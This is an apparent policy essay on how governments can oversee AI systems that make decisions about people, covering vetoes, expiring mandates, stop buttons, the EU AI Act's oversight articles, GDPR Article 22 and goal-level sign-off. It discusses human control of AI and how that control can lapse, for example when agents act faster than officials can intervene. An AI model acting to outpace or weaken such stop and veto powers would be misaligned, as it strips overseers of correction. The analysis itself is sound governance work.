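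Since *Chadha*, Congress has had to pass a law to block an agency's decision. The Congressional Review Act of 1996 makes this easier. *The Congressional Review Act in 2025* (Hart-Curran, 2026) explains that agencies must send new rules to Congress, which then has 60 legislative days to use a fast-track procedure for passing a resolution against a rule, with only a simple majority needed in the Senate. If the president signs the resolution, the rule is void, and the agency may not issue another in "substantially the same" form.

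The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, had 92,249 rules in its database by 20 January 2026, according to the Competitive Enterprise Institute's *GAO database on rules and major rules*. By then Congress had overturned 42 rules, about one for every 2,200 in the database. It overturned another in April.

GAO's *FAQs on the Congressional Review Act* lists 43 rules overturned through this congressional veto, 42 of which date from an earlier president's term. The other came from a regulator whose head the previous president had appointed. Presidents seldom agree to overturn their own agencies' rules. They have vetoed 17 resolutions to do so, and Joe Biden vetoed 11 of those in 2023 and 2024, according to Ballotpedia's *Federal agency rules repealed under the Congressional Review Act*. For most of a president's term, then, Congress usually needs the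 consent of the person whose administration made the rule. A minister who has promised savings from an AI system would likewise be a poor choice as the only person who can block its decisions.

### What a veto needs in order to work

Someone can veto a decision only if they know about it, and a time limit makes sense only if everyone knows when it starts. Neither condition is reliably met under the Congressional Review Act. Agencies do not usually send Congress documents such as guidance and land orders, so the review period for these never starts or expires, according to the GW Regulatory Studies Center's *The Continued Evolution of the Congressional Review Act* (2026). In April 2026, Congress used this gap to overturn a January 2023 order that had stopped mining on federal land in northern Minnesota. The lack of notice had initially kept the order out of the review process, but it also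 meant that nobody could rely on the order, because Congress could still overturn it years later.

Even a rule that Congress receives on time can stay open to challenge for months. If it arrives near the end of a session, the review period starts again in the next one. The Congressional Research Service (2026) estimated that this applied to rules submitted from 19 August 2025 until the session ended in January.

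A veto also needs a delay before the decision takes effect. In 2016, a British parliamentary committee spotted a drafting error in regulations on housing and homelessness a fortnight after they had come into force. Under the US law, most major rules cannot take effect for 60 days. GAO's *Congressional Review Act* (2026) found that agencies had set effective dates too early for 119 of the 462 major rules they issued between January 2021 and January 2025. Officials at the four agencies GAO examined were unsure what counted as the day Congress received a rule, which has to be delivered on paper.

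Software can record when it notified an official, but if that alert was one of 10,000, the official was notified only formally. Delay can also do harm: most applicants for a parking permit can wait a day, but that is too long to wait before cutting off an intruder.

If officials can easily reverse a decision, they may not need a delay. An agency that wrongly refuses a benefit can pay it later with interest, but it cannot undo a deportation to a country where the person is then imprisoned. Gardhouse and colleagues write that rolling back an AI agent's actions requires a safe earlier state to return to, which may not exist.

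Decisions also become harder to reverse as other systems act on them. If wrongly refusing a benefit leads a school to cancel a child's free meals and a landlord to start an eviction, paying the benefit later repairs only part of the damage. A long delay before a decision takes effect is therefore most valuable when the decision is hard to undo.

The officials in the 10,000-decision example fail mainly because they review the wrong decisions. Suppose a screening program picks their 200 decisions instead, and its selection includes 80 of the 100 harmful ones. The officials still recognise only 60% of the harmful decisions they review, but they now block 48 a day instead of 1.2. No good decision has to wait, and the agency needs no more staff. The other 52 harmful decisions still take effect, so this would not be good enough for decisions about detention.

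Complaints can also draw attention to mistakes, but only to some kinds. A woman who loses her benefit has good reason to object, but a company that wins a contract it should have lost will keep quiet, and the losing bidders may not know enough to complain.

Blocking a decision achieves little if the system soon makes nearly the same one again. American courts have begun to face this problem. In 2016 the Federal Communications Commission issued a broad privacy order that included rules on reporting data breaches, and Congress overturned it in 2017. In 2024 the commission issued a new order about data breaches alone. A federal appeals court upheld the new order in August 2025, mainly because the two orders as a whole differed so much in scope. Hart-Curran reports that the dissenting judge thought this reasoning let agencies get around Congress by making minor technical changes.

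After an official vetoes a decision, an AI system could produce 50 variants of it in an hour, even if no one intends to evade the veto. The official therefore needs the power to suspend all decisions of that kind until someone finds the cause.

### Powers that lapse unless someone renews them

Under automatic expiry, as under advance approval, silence counts as a no, but approval is needed much less often. Some British statutory instruments come into force as soon as a minister signs them and lapse unless Parliament approves them within a set time. In Colorado, Tennessee and Utah, agencies' rules expire after a fixed period unless the legislature passes a law to extend them.

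Suppose an AI system's authority to make decisions lapses every six months unless the minister renews it. If the system makes 10,000 decisions a day, 250 days a year, the minister decides on two renewals a year instead of 2.5 million individual cases. That leaves time to read the test results, ask why appeals have risen in one region, and refuse to renew. The renewal could be a meaningful sign-off even though the minister has not seen any individual cases.

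An expiry date does not prevent or correct mistakes made between renewals. If 1% of decisions are harmful, the system makes 12,500 harmful decisions in that time, so the agency still needs a veto and an appeals process.

Renewal can also become routine. In 1974 Parliament passed emergency anti-terrorism powers in an Act with "Temporary Provisions" in its title, and it kept renewing or re-enacting versions of them until it passed a permanent law in 2000. But expiry clauses sometimes take effect. In March 2020 three American surveillance powers lapsed because Congress did not agree on a renewal, although investigators could still use them in existing cases.

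How easily ministers can refuse to renew an AI system's authority depends largely on what happens when it lapses. The US Congress has to renew most of the government's day-to-day funding regularly, and in autumn 2025 its failure to agree shut down much of the government for 43 days. Ministers who expect similar chaos will renew the system's authority whatever the test results show. They can refuse more easily if the lapse has a tolerable result, such as existing payments continuing at last month's rate while people handle new claims.

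### Stopping the whole system

A person needs to know much less to stop a system than to approve its decisions in advance. If the share of harmful decisions in a weekly sample jumps from 1% to 4%, a minister has good reason to consider halting the system, even if nobody can explain any of the decisions. A single order is also enough to stop the system, however many decisions it makes. The EU's AI Act will require high-risk systems to have a stop button or something similar.

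Gardhouse and colleagues warn that kill switches, which shut a system down when certain events occur, work only if someone can specify those events in advance, which is often impossible for AI agents in new situations. A person with stop authority can also react to events nobody thought to list, provided they notice them in time. The value of stop authority depends on how reliably anyone can shut down a highly capable AI system, which is a separate technical question.

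Even when officials can reliably stop an AI system, stopping it can do more damage than leaving it on. Suppose an agency's system makes 10,000 decisions a day, of which 4% are harmful. Each harmful decision does £2,000 of damage, and each decision the agency fails to make costs the applicant £100. Leaving the system on does £800,000 of damage a day, while turning it off does £1 million if no staff can take over. A sensible minister would stop it only if more than 5% of its decisions were harmful.

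If caseworkers can take over half the cases, turning the system off costs only £500,000 a day. If we ignore the caseworkers' own mistakes, the minister should now stop the system once more than 2.5% of its decisions are harmful. As those caseworkers retire without being replaced, the minister will have to tolerate more harm, although the legal power to stop the system stays the same.

One argument is that the power to stop an AI system comes to exist only in name. A power is a real check only if its holder could plausibly use it. Once an AI system pays every pension and no one else knows how, stopping it would hurt more people than almost any fault in it. Nobody would use the power, and everyone, including the system's supplier, would know that.

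Stopping a system that demands money or selects people for investigation is usually less disruptive than stopping one that pays people's living expenses, such as a pension system. When the Australian government gave up Robodebt's income averaging in November 2019, it lost revenue, but nobody went without a benefit payment. An agency can also limit a stop to one region or one type of claim.

The best reply to the objection that stopping an AI system would disrupt essential services too much is that a government can pay for backup staff. If a caseworker needs 30 minutes to decide a claim without AI, each can decide 14 a day, and the agency would need about 714 caseworkers to replace the system. It would need 143 to handle only the most urgent fifth of claims, which would cost about £7 million a year at £50,000 each.

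On ordinary days, they could redo the sample of claims that the agency uses to measure the system's error rate. They would then stay in practice, unlike the pilots of Air France flight 447.

Officials also need to rehearse their plan for taking over when an AI system is stopped. In May 2017 the WannaCry malware locked computers across England's National Health Service, and hospitals and surgeries cancelled an estimated 19,000 appointments. The National Audit Office found that the health department had a plan for responding to such an attack but had not tested it locally.

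An agency could switch its AI system off in one region for a day every few months and count the claims that go unanswered. The test might also reveal that another department's software relies on the system without anyone having recorded it. Stopping for a planned day in a quiet month is much easier than stopping for three weeks in winter, so a successful test shows only that a short stop is possible. It still gives the minister a tested estimate of the disruption a stop would cause.

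Spare staff are an obvious target for savings, particularly if the system has worked well for years. A government that wants to keep the staff could make the system's authority to operate depend on passing the rehearsal, so that cutting them would also mean giving up the system.

People cannot serve as the fallback for work they could never do, such as blocking an intruder within a second. For such work, the agency would need a simpler program that it understands better, and would have to keep updating and testing that program long after it stopped using it daily.

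## Human oversight duties in the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act will require "high-risk" AI systems to come with a way for people to override and stop them. High-risk systems include many that governments use to make decisions about individuals. With one exception, the Act's main article on oversight does not require anyone to approve a decision before it takes effect.

The Act divides oversight duties between providers, who develop an AI system or sell it under their own name, and deployers, who use it. If a city council buys a system for assessing housing benefit claims, the software company is the provider and the council is the deployer.

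### What Article 14 requires

The first paragraph of the consolidated text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use, so a year-end audit alone would not be enough.

Under the second paragraph of Article 14, human oversight aims to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, especially those that remain after the provider has met the Act's other requirements. This covers only one of the four purposes of a signature, catching errors. The article does not deal with who gives a decision legal force, who answers for it in public, or whether voters have consented to it.

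Under the third paragraph, oversight must be proportionate to the system's risks, autonomy and setting. The provider can build safeguards into the system, specify measures for the deployer to carry out, or both. For example, the provider might design a screen that shows the most doubtful claims first, and tell the council that one person should check no more than 60 claims a day.

The fourth paragraph lists what the system must enable its overseers to do, "as appropriate and proportionate":

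1. understand what the system can and cannot do, and monitor it well enough to notice when something is wrong;
2. remain aware of automation bias;
3. interpret its output correctly;
4. decide in any particular situation not to use the system, or to disregard, override or reverse its output;
5. interrupt it with a stop button or something similar, so that it halts in a safe state.

An official can have all five abilities without ever using them. Suppose a system pays or refuses 10,000 claims a day, and trained officials can reverse any decision and halt the system. This arrangement can satisfy Article 14(4) even if nobody reads a claim before the system decides it. The officials have a veto and stop authority, but the system's decisions take effect without their sign-off.

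The exception is in the fifth paragraph, which covers remote biometric identification, such as identifying a face in a crowd by comparing it with a database. A deployer may not act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. If each of them wrongly confirms 20% of false matches, and they make their mistakes independently, both will confirm only 4%. The second person adds much less protection if the false match is a lookalike who would fool almost anyone.

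The two-person rule requires affirmative approval in the strict sense, but the state is exempt from it in policing, migration, border control and asylum where the rule is considered disproportionate under EU or national law. Governments have most reason to identify strangers in these areas, and a mistake there can lead to an arrest.

The Act still gives some protection to people whom the police look for in recorded footage. Under the text on the European Commission's *Article 26* page, police may not take a decision that has adverse legal effects on someone based solely on a match in that footage. To search for a particular suspect or convicted person in this way, they generally also need permission from a judge or from an administrative authority whose decisions a court can review. They must request it within 48 hours.

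### Providers build the controls and deployers find the people

Article 26 requires deployers to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. These requirements cover several of the conditions for meaningful sign-off. The list omits time to look at each case, although "support" arguably includes it, and there is no explicit protection for officials who often override the system.

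Deployers must also suspend a system if they have reason to think that using it as instructed may endanger people's health, safety or fundamental rights. This duty goes further than giving an official the power to stop a system, because the official may decide not to use it. Deployers must also keep the system's logs for at least six months, unless other laws provide otherwise. Six months of logs could leave investigators with very little evidence in a case like Robodebt, which ran for four years.

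A government department can be both provider and deployer. According to the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), an organisation may take on a provider's duties if it changes the purpose of a general-purpose system in a way that makes the system high-risk. A ministry that bought an AI system to draft letters and then used it to decide asylum claims could therefore have to design the human oversight as well as staff it.

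Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, point out that the Act mentions automation bias only in the provider's duties, although the deployer controls many of its causes, such as workload and tiredness. The company selling the benefits system can put a warning on the screen, but it cannot stop the council from giving each official 300 claims a day. Laux and Ruschemeier think the deployer's duty to provide competent overseers can plausibly be read as requiring those overseers to be aware of automation bias.

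IAPP's *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss* reports that some teams treat an organisational chart as proof that they have assigned competent overseers. A chart shows who is responsible for checking the system, but not whether that person has ever seen it make a mistake.

### Which government decisions count as high-risk

Annex III of the Act lists high-risk uses by area. The version in the Future of Life Institute's *Annex III* includes systems that public authorities use to:

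- decide who is eligible for essential benefits and services, or reduce, revoke or reclaim them;
- assess applications for asylum, visas and residence permits;
- assess the risk that someone will commit a crime or become a victim of one;
- help judges research the law and apply it to a case;
- decide who gets a place at a school, or mark students' work;
- prioritise emergency calls.

A system can be high-risk even if it only advises an official. The European Commission's *Essential Services* page gives the example of a system that recommends to a case handler whether to grant unemployment benefit. Another example is a system that flags suspicious benefit claims for a person to investigate, because a flag can delay or endanger the payment. The Dutch tax authority's model worked in much the same way, choosing which childcare benefit applications officials examined.

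*EU AI Act Commission draft guidelines high risk AI systems*, by the law firm Arthur Cox, explains that the Commission's draft treats human involvement as a requirement for high-risk systems, not a way to avoid that classification. Adding a human signature would therefore not exempt an agency's system. The American approach is almost the reverse, since an agency can avoid the "high-impact" label by arguing that AI is not the principal basis for a decision.

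The Act partly exempts tools that do only narrow or preparatory tasks. The Commission would exempt a system that summarises medical reports for a benefits official, provided the official must review the relevant information in the reports before deciding. As with the asylum summaries, that review would use up much of the time saved, but without it there is no reason to exempt the system.

The Act's list of high-risk uses omits much of what ministers personally sign, including national budgets, hospital closures, pension reform and the award of public contracts. Article 14 will therefore require human oversight of an AI system that assesses a person's disability benefit, but not of one that recommends closing a town's hospital. The Act also excludes systems used only for military, defence or national security purposes.

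The Act also does not cover every automated decision. A system counts as AI only if it infers how to produce its output, so the Act probably would not have covered Robodebt's fixed rule of dividing annual income between fortnights.

### A right to an explanation

Article 86 gives some of the people affected by a decision a right to "clear and meaningful explanations" from the deployer. They can ask what role the AI system played and what the main elements of the decision were. According to the European Commission's *Article 86* page, the right covers decisions based on the output of most Annex III systems. The decision must have legal effects or similarly significant effects on the person, in a way that they consider harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights.

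A woman who loses her housing benefit could learn, for example, that the system estimated her income from bank records and that an official accepted the estimate. She might then notice that the system had counted a loan from her sister as earnings. BEUC, a European consumer organisation, argues in *Consumers' right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026) that explanations must enable people to challenge decisions effectively.

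The right does not oblige the agency to trace how the system reached its estimate. Other laws can restrict the right, and it applies only where EU law does not already provide the same right. It also does not help someone who never learns that an AI system was involved, although Article 26 requires deployers to tell people when a high-risk system makes or helps to make decisions about them.

### The law in December 2026

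Very little of this applies yet. Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, which amended the AI Act, came into force on 27 July 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). It left the wording of Articles 14 and 26 unchanged but delayed their application to Annex III systems from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. For AI in regulated products, such as medical devices, the new date is 2 August 2028. The Commission's draft guidelines give public authorities until 2 August 2030 to make older systems comply.

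Steptoe's *EU AI Act amendments enter into force* explains that the postponement covers the first three sections of Chapter III. Article 86 is in Chapter IX, so it seems to have applied since August 2026. But the rule that makes Annex III systems high-risk is in Chapter III, so an agency could argue that it has no high-risk systems yet and therefore no duty to explain under Article 86.

The amendment also softened a general duty to train staff. Employers must support their staff's "AI literacy" but do not have to guarantee that anyone reaches a particular level. People who oversee high-risk systems will still need the competence that Article 26 requires.

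One reason for the delay was a lack of technical standards. A provider that follows an official "harmonised standard" is presumed to comply with the corresponding part of the Act. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing updated in October 2026, reports that the European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. They published the first of these standards, on quality management, in October 2026, and the others were still in development.

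Official guidance on oversight is similarly thin. The Commission's draft guidelines of May 2026 cover only which systems are high-risk, and in them the Commission promises later guidelines on how to meet the requirements. Spain's AI supervisory agency, AESIA, has published its own guide to Article 14, *Human oversight guideline*. Uuk (2026) reports in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* that in November the Commission asked for comments on a template for the fundamental rights assessments that some deployers must complete before using a system. These assessments have to describe the deployer's oversight arrangements, so the template may do more than Article 14 to make agencies write down who is checking what.

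Raposo (2026) argues in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* that the Act demands too much of high-risk systems and that the amendment only postponed the problem. McClune (2026) complains in *Under the EU AI Act, the human in the loop* that nobody has explained how to provide the required overseer or how to enforce the rule. Both could be right, since not knowing what would satisfy a duty can make it expensive to prepare for.

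### Knowing about a bias does not remove it

Laux and Ruschemeier believe that Article 14 is the first provision of EU law to name a cognitive bias. They found no convincing reason in the Act's history for naming only automation bias. People can also trust a system too little, and an official who rejects sound recommendations may harm the people the Act is meant to protect.

The obvious weakness of Article 14 is that it addresses automation bias by requiring awareness of it. Experiments on automation bias suggest that people miss errors because the errors are hard to see and their workload is heavy, and a warning changes neither. Laux and Ruschemeier fear that providers will treat the duty as a requirement to notify users of the bias. An official might dismiss such a notice every morning and still approve everything the system recommends.

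They reply that the first paragraph of Article 14 requires oversight to be effective, so providers should have to take measures that actually reduce the bias. They also propose that harmonised standards refer to the latest research. This reading is sensible, but it could tempt a provider to make its system display more uncertainty than is warranted, in order to show that officials are not over-relying on it. Officials would then override the system more often, and the provider would look compliant while claimants suffered from the extra mistakes.

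It would also be hard to prove that automation bias affected a particular decision. An official who wrongly approves one refusal may have been biased, careless or unlucky. Laux and Ruschemeier suggest that expert witnesses could examine people's working conditions and the time stamps on their decisions. If an official approved 90 refusals in ten minutes, the time stamps alone would show that the official had not reviewed them properly.

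In other cases, nobody can say what the unbiased answer was. Laux and Ruschemeier discuss a hiring system whose provider promises to select people from minority groups at a rate at least 80% of that for the most successful group. If the system selects 30% of women and 40% of men, the ratio is 75%, and the overseer has evidence that something is wrong. But the overseer cannot tell from the ratio which of the rejected women should have had an interview.

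### No agreed test of "effective"

*How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (Langer, Lazar and Baum, 2025) describes two ways to check whether an organisation has complied. An auditor can use a checklist, asking whether there is a stop button and whether the overseer has been trained. Or researchers can watch overseers at work and measure whether they notice bad outputs and override them correctly.

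Checklists take few resources, but an organisation can satisfy every item and still have overseers who fail to notice problems. Experiments can test whether overseers notice them, but they need specialists, their results may not apply in other settings, and an agency may have to repeat them whenever the system or the staff change. Langer and colleagues suggest combining the two, for example by running an experiment when the checklist does not give a clear answer. They warn that without concrete standards "virtually any implementation could be considered compliant".

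The burden of testing depends heavily on the size of the organisation. A national benefits agency that tests 30 officials for a day each month uses 360 working days a year, or fewer than two full-time posts. That is little time for an agency with thousands of staff, and planted errors would make the test fairly easy to run. A town council with two benefits officials could not learn much by testing them, and would have to rely on the provider's results from other councils.

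Even a good experiment needs a pass mark, and the Act does not settle whether officials who catch 60% of the planted errors are overseeing the system effectively. The answer should depend on how the missed errors affect people, and perhaps on whether anyone could catch more. Until standards or court rulings provide a figure, an agency is probably safest choosing its own before the test and publishing it with the results. Langer and colleagues point out that organisations can otherwise justify almost any arrangement afterwards as the best possible one.

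Enforcement against governments may be weaker still. A company that breaks these rules can face a large fine, but the Act lets each member state decide how far its authorities can fine public bodies. That choice may not matter much, because such a fine moves money from one part of the state to another, as the Dutch tax authority's fine did.

### Systems that people cannot interpret or keep up with

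Article 14 requires a system to enable its overseers to interpret its output correctly. The European Commission explains on its *AI Act* page that it is often impossible to find out why an AI system made a particular decision, and gives this as a reason for the Act. In *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs*, Andrews interviewed the researcher Cornelia Kutterer, who thought people would find it challenging to oversee systems they could not understand, however much training they had. Kutterer hoped the Act would push developers to research the problem.

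One reply is that interpreting an output is different from explaining how the system produced it. If an AI system estimates a 70% chance that a claimant is eligible for a benefit, the official needs to know that about 70 in 100 such claimants are eligible, and that the figure is less reliable for the self-employed. This distinction works well for scores but badly for a 40-page argument that a refugee's account is false, because an official who cannot assess the argument has not really interpreted it.

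Even when an AI agent's output is clear, it can act too quickly for an official to intervene in time. Suppose an agent takes one minute to read a case file, stop a payment, notify the landlord and update two other departments' records. An official who then presses the stop button can halt the agent, but the landlord already has the message. The European Parliament recognised part of this difficulty before the Act passed, in an opinion quoted by Laux and Ruschemeier. It accepted that keeping a human in the loop is not feasible in every case, and called for safety by design as well as oversight.

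Article 14 allows an AI agent to delay its irreversible steps, because oversight must match the system's autonomy and can consist of measures the provider builds in. In an eviction case, the agent could update records at once but wait a day before telling the landlord. If the provider cannot separate the reversible steps from the irreversible ones, it will struggle to show that the agent can stop "in a safe state", and an agency should not use the agent for evictions.

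Providers of general-purpose agents cannot easily avoid these duties with a disclaimer. Under the Commission's draft, a system that its provider presents as suitable for almost anything counts as high-risk if it could foreseeably do high-risk work. Terms of service that rule out benefits decisions do not exempt the system if the provider's advertisements show a benefits office using it.

### Decisions based "solely" on automation

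Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018, instead gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The right has exceptions for contracts, explicit consent, and decisions that a law authorises with suitable safeguards. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person can still insist on human intervention, give their side and contest the decision.

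Adding a person to a decision can take it outside Article 22 of the GDPR, which gives agencies a reason to add a ceremonial signature. European data protection regulators tried to remove that incentive in guidance they revised in 2018, which requires the person to have the authority and competence to change the decision and rules out a "token gesture". Under the AI Act, by contrast, a high-risk system stays high-risk when a person is added, and it must have an overseer.

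The EU's Court of Justice made token human involvement riskier in the *SCHUFA* case of December 2023. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, had given a loan applicant a poor score, and a bank refused the loan. The applicant wanted to know how SCHUFA had calculated the score, but the agency kept the weight of each factor secret. SCHUFA argued that it had only supplied information and the bank had made the decision.

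The court disagreed and held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it in deciding whether to offer a contract. According to the German court that referred the case, a low score led banks to refuse a loan in almost every case. The judges also worried about a gap in protection. The bank did not know how SCHUFA had calculated the score, and SCHUFA would have had no duty to explain it if only the bank's refusal counted as a decision.

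The same reasoning could apply to a benefits office that refuses nearly everyone who gets a low score from an outside company's AI system. Even if officials sign every letter, the score could be the legally important decision. The ruling does not specify how strongly an official must rely on a score for the score to count as the decision. It is also hard to apply to very accurate systems, because an official's constant agreement with the system does not show whether they considered each case.

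Britain's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 puts the test into legislation. It treats a decision as based solely on automated processing if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Anyone applying the test must consider, among other things, how far the decision rests on profiling, the automated use of personal data to evaluate someone. The Act allows more automated decisions than the old law did, but keeps tighter limits on those that rely on sensitive data such as health records. People subject to significant automated decisions can still ask for a human to intervene.

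The British definition depends on what the person contributed to the decision, so a signature alone should not count. But "meaningful" is almost as vague as "effective", and the Act lets a minister specify by regulation what counts as meaningful involvement. A minister could use this power to add useful detail, such as a minimum time per case, or to declare the government's own procedures meaningful. Both Houses of Parliament must approve such regulations, but they very rarely reject them.

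### When the system is better than its overseer

The hardest case for Article 14 is a system that makes fewer mistakes than the official who can override it. Suppose an AI system wrongly decides 5 of every 1,000 benefit claims, while an official working alone would wrongly decide 50. For simplicity, assume that each claim is either valid or not and that their mistakes are independent.

The official and the system will disagree about 54 or 55 claims in 1,000. The official will be right about fewer than 5 of these and the system about the other 50. An official who overrides the system at every disagreement will raise the number of wrong decisions from 5 to 50. Article 14's stated aim is to minimise risk, but it requires the official to have the power to override the system "in any particular situation".

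Disagreements are still a useful warning, because those 55 claims include nearly all the system's errors. The agency could give them to a more experienced team. But the team would have to decide more than 91% of them correctly to do better than simply following the system, and they are likely to be difficult. The agency would also have to pay the first official to decide all 1,000 claims from scratch.

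None of this makes the system unlawful. Article 14 requires that officials be able to override the system, but it sets no minimum number of overrides. An official who knows that the system is right 995 times in 1,000 can reasonably decide to follow it, and doing so is not necessarily over-reliance. The official should override it only when they have information the system lacks, for example when a claimant has just phoned to say that the payslips in her file belong to someone else with the same name.

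An overseer who decides individual claims less accurately than the system can still find a pattern in its errors. Suppose the agency makes 200,000 decisions a day and the system gets 1,000 of them wrong. Suppose also that 4,000 of the claims come from people who care for a relative, and that 400 of the errors are among them. The system's error rate for carers is then 10%, twice the officials' rate of 5%. An overseer can discover this by having a sample of carers' claims carefully decided again, and can then stop the system for carers only and pass their claims to officials. That would cut the daily errors from 1,000 to 800.

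If an official stopped the AI system, the agency would need about 286 caseworkers, each handling 14 claims a day, to take over its work. Article 14 requires the system to have a stop button, but does not expressly require the agency to keep anyone who can do that work.

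## Moving sign-off up to goals and constraints

An official who decides benefit claims less accurately than an AI system may still be the right person to say what the system should aim for. Under goal-level sign-off, a minister or senior official approves the aims, trade-offs and limits the system works under, and the system makes the individual decisions. A minister could sign ten such mandates a year and spend several days on each.

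People already direct AI agents in roughly this way. The OECD working group on agentic AI describes a person as "setting the goal and the boundaries rather than directing each step". Its members, who come from several governments and were giving their own views, also think AI capabilities are developing faster than the arrangements for governing them.

### Control through the objective

*Regulating by Robot* (Coglianese and Lehr, 2017) examines whether American agencies could lawfully let machine-learning systems make rules and decide cases. Congress may hand power to an agency only if it supplies an "intelligible principle" to guide the agency, and courts have accepted principles as vague as acting in the "public interest". A machine-learning system needs an objective function, a mathematical statement of what it should maximise. The paper argues that if a vague goal is enough for a human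 agency, a precise one must be enough for a machine.

American courts are more hostile when Congress gives public power to private companies, because companies have their own interests. Coglianese and Lehr argued that an algorithm, by contrast, pursues whatever objective officials give it. Nobody accuses food regulators of handing over their powers when they use a thermometer to find the best temperature for storing fish. Officials can reject an algorithm's choices, change its objective or switch it off, and they keep ultimate control as long as one of them has to sign the resulting rules.

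A system that suspends benefits acts on what it measures, so it is more like a thermostat than a thermometer. *When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (2026), a theoretical paper on AI agents, counts a setpoint, such as the temperature on a thermostat, as a minimal mandate, because the person who chooses it gives the device a task that they can change or cancel. Telling an AI system to reduce fraud leaves far more unspecified than setting a fridge to 4°C does.

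Part of the 2017 argument is also out of date. Coglianese and Lehr assumed that officials would set the objective and list the possible rules, and that the algorithm would pick the best one. They expected the most important policy choices to stay with people because nobody could reduce them to a formula. Today's AI systems can draft the possible rules themselves and accept goals in ordinary language. The most important choices still involve value judgements, but the lack of a formula no longer prevents officials from giving them to AI.

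Coglianese (2021) later argued in *Administrative Law in the Automated State* that responsible use of machine learning might serve expertise and democratic accountability better than existing administration does. One reason this is plausible is that a minister can read and change the numerical threshold at which an AI system treats a case as suspicious, whereas caseworkers each apply their own threshold, which no minister has approved.

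Other legal systems may need new legislation before they can use goal-level sign-off. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) warns that in Australia an output that no authorised officer has adopted may not be a decision. The majority in *Pintarich* held much the same about the tax office's letter. A deeming provision like the one in Australia's Migration Act would solve that problem, but the paper also raises doubts about whether Australia's constitution allows government to delegate core functions without meaningful oversight.

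### Citizens choose the ends

The philosopher Thomas Christiano proposed a similar division of labour for democracy in the 1990s. Citizens have jobs and families and cannot master every policy. *Democracy, Public Equality and the Modern State* (Christiano 2015) restates his view that they are still in the "driver's seat" if they choose society's aims and everyone else faithfully pursues them. The aims must be reasonably definite, and citizens must also decide what limits to respect and how to weigh aims that conflict.

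Christiano gave citizens this job because there is no public standard of moral expertise. People disagree deeply about which values matter most, and any official ranking of who judges values best would favour some people's interests over others'. His argument, like Estlund's objection to rule by experts, applies to an AI system however well it forecasts.

Christiano originally thought it was enough for experts to pursue the citizens' aims, even if the citizens could not tell whether they did. The philosopher Snježana Prijić-Samaržija persuaded him that this was an unattractive picture of democracy. Citizens also need reasonable confidence that the experts are pursuing their aims, and a way to find out when they are not. They can get this without becoming experts, as long as rival experts and parties have reasons to expose bad work. Sign-off on an AI system's goal therefore needs to be backed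 by regular reports, and by outsiders with the access and motive to test them.

Voters seldom choose aims as precisely as Christiano's scheme requires. A party may win an election on a promise to be tough on fraud, but it will not have said how many honest people it is willing to suspend. Green's proposal to move oversight from individual officials to institutions includes a way to put such questions to the public between elections.

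Under that proposal, an agency must first publish a written case for using an algorithm. It has to show that the use does not cross a "red line", which it would if it violated basic rights no matter how accurate the tool was. It must also show that the decision suits an algorithm, that the algorithm is trustworthy enough for the stakes, and that experiments support any human oversight the plan relies on. The public or an elected body has to approve the plan before the agency can use the tool. Green's local model is Cambridge, Massachusetts, where a 2018 ordinance requires city departments to win the council's approval, after a public discussion, before they use surveillance technology.

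This would move the argument about blame earlier. Police in Detroit wrongly arrested a Black man after a false facial recognition match, and the police chief blamed sloppy detective work. But according to Green, the chief had also admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time. Under Green's scheme, the chief would have had to defend that figure in public before any officer could use the system.

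Approving a tool still doesn't mean approving its aims. A council could read a careful report on a fraud detection system, conclude that the system is accurate, and never learn how the agency intends to configure it.

### One goal, two settings

Suppose a minister signs off on the goal of cutting fraud in 1,000,000 benefit claims, of which 20,000 are fraudulent. The agency can run its AI system at either of two settings.

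| | Strict setting | Lenient setting |
|---|---|---|
| Fraudulent claims caught | 15,000 | 10,000 |
| Fraudulent claims missed | 5,000 | 10,000 |
| Honest claimants suspended | 15,000 | 2,000 |
| Share of suspensions that are wrong | 50% | 17% |
| Claims handled correctly | 98.0% | 98.8% |

Both settings cut fraud, so both satisfy the signed goal. The strict one catches 5,000 more fraudulent claims but suspends 13,000 more honest people, or 2.6 for each extra fraudulent claim caught. Whether that is acceptable is the most important moral question in the policy, and someone other than the minister answered it, perhaps an analyst adjusting a threshold. Coglianese and Lehr warned that junior analysts might choose settings without realising how far the effects would reach, and asked who should have the power to turn a moral judgement into a ratio of errors.

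If the average fraudulent claim costs £3,000, the strict setting saves another £15 million. That saving is worthwhile only if the average wrongful suspension does less than about £1,150 of harm. The harm may be much smaller than that for a claimant who has savings and gets the money back in three days, but it is far greater for one who misses the rent and loses a home.

A minister who asks for accuracy instead is still choosing how to weigh missed fraud against suspending honest claimants. The strict setting handles 98% of claims correctly, but so would a system that never suspended anybody. Telling the system to be as accurate as possible would produce the lenient setting, but only because accuracy gives the two errors equal weight.

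*Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (Caputo 2026) calls this "values laundering", which means hiding a choice about values behind an algorithm's apparent neutrality. At the strict setting, the minister could tell Parliament that the system had identified 30,000 suspicious claims. At the lenient setting, the figure would be 12,000. In either case the minister would be presenting the figure as a discovery, although it depended partly on the decision about which setting to use.

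Caputo wants agencies to record how they set weights and tolerable error rates. These records would help journalists and courts find the choice, but an analyst could still make that choice alone and record it faithfully. The choice becomes the minister's only if the numbers are in the document the minister signs.

### What a mandate would contain

*When Intelligence Becomes Agency* defines a mandate as a record of what an agent may do for someone, including its goals, scope, duration, tolerance for risk and constraints. The person who grants it must be able to revoke it. For the fraud system, it might look like this:

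| Part of the mandate | What the minister might sign |
|---|---|
| Objective | Reduce the number of fraudulent claims that the agency pays |
| Weights between aims | Count one wrongful suspension as equal to two missed frauds |
| Forbidden actions | Never treat nationality as a sign of fraud; never demand repayment while an appeal is open |
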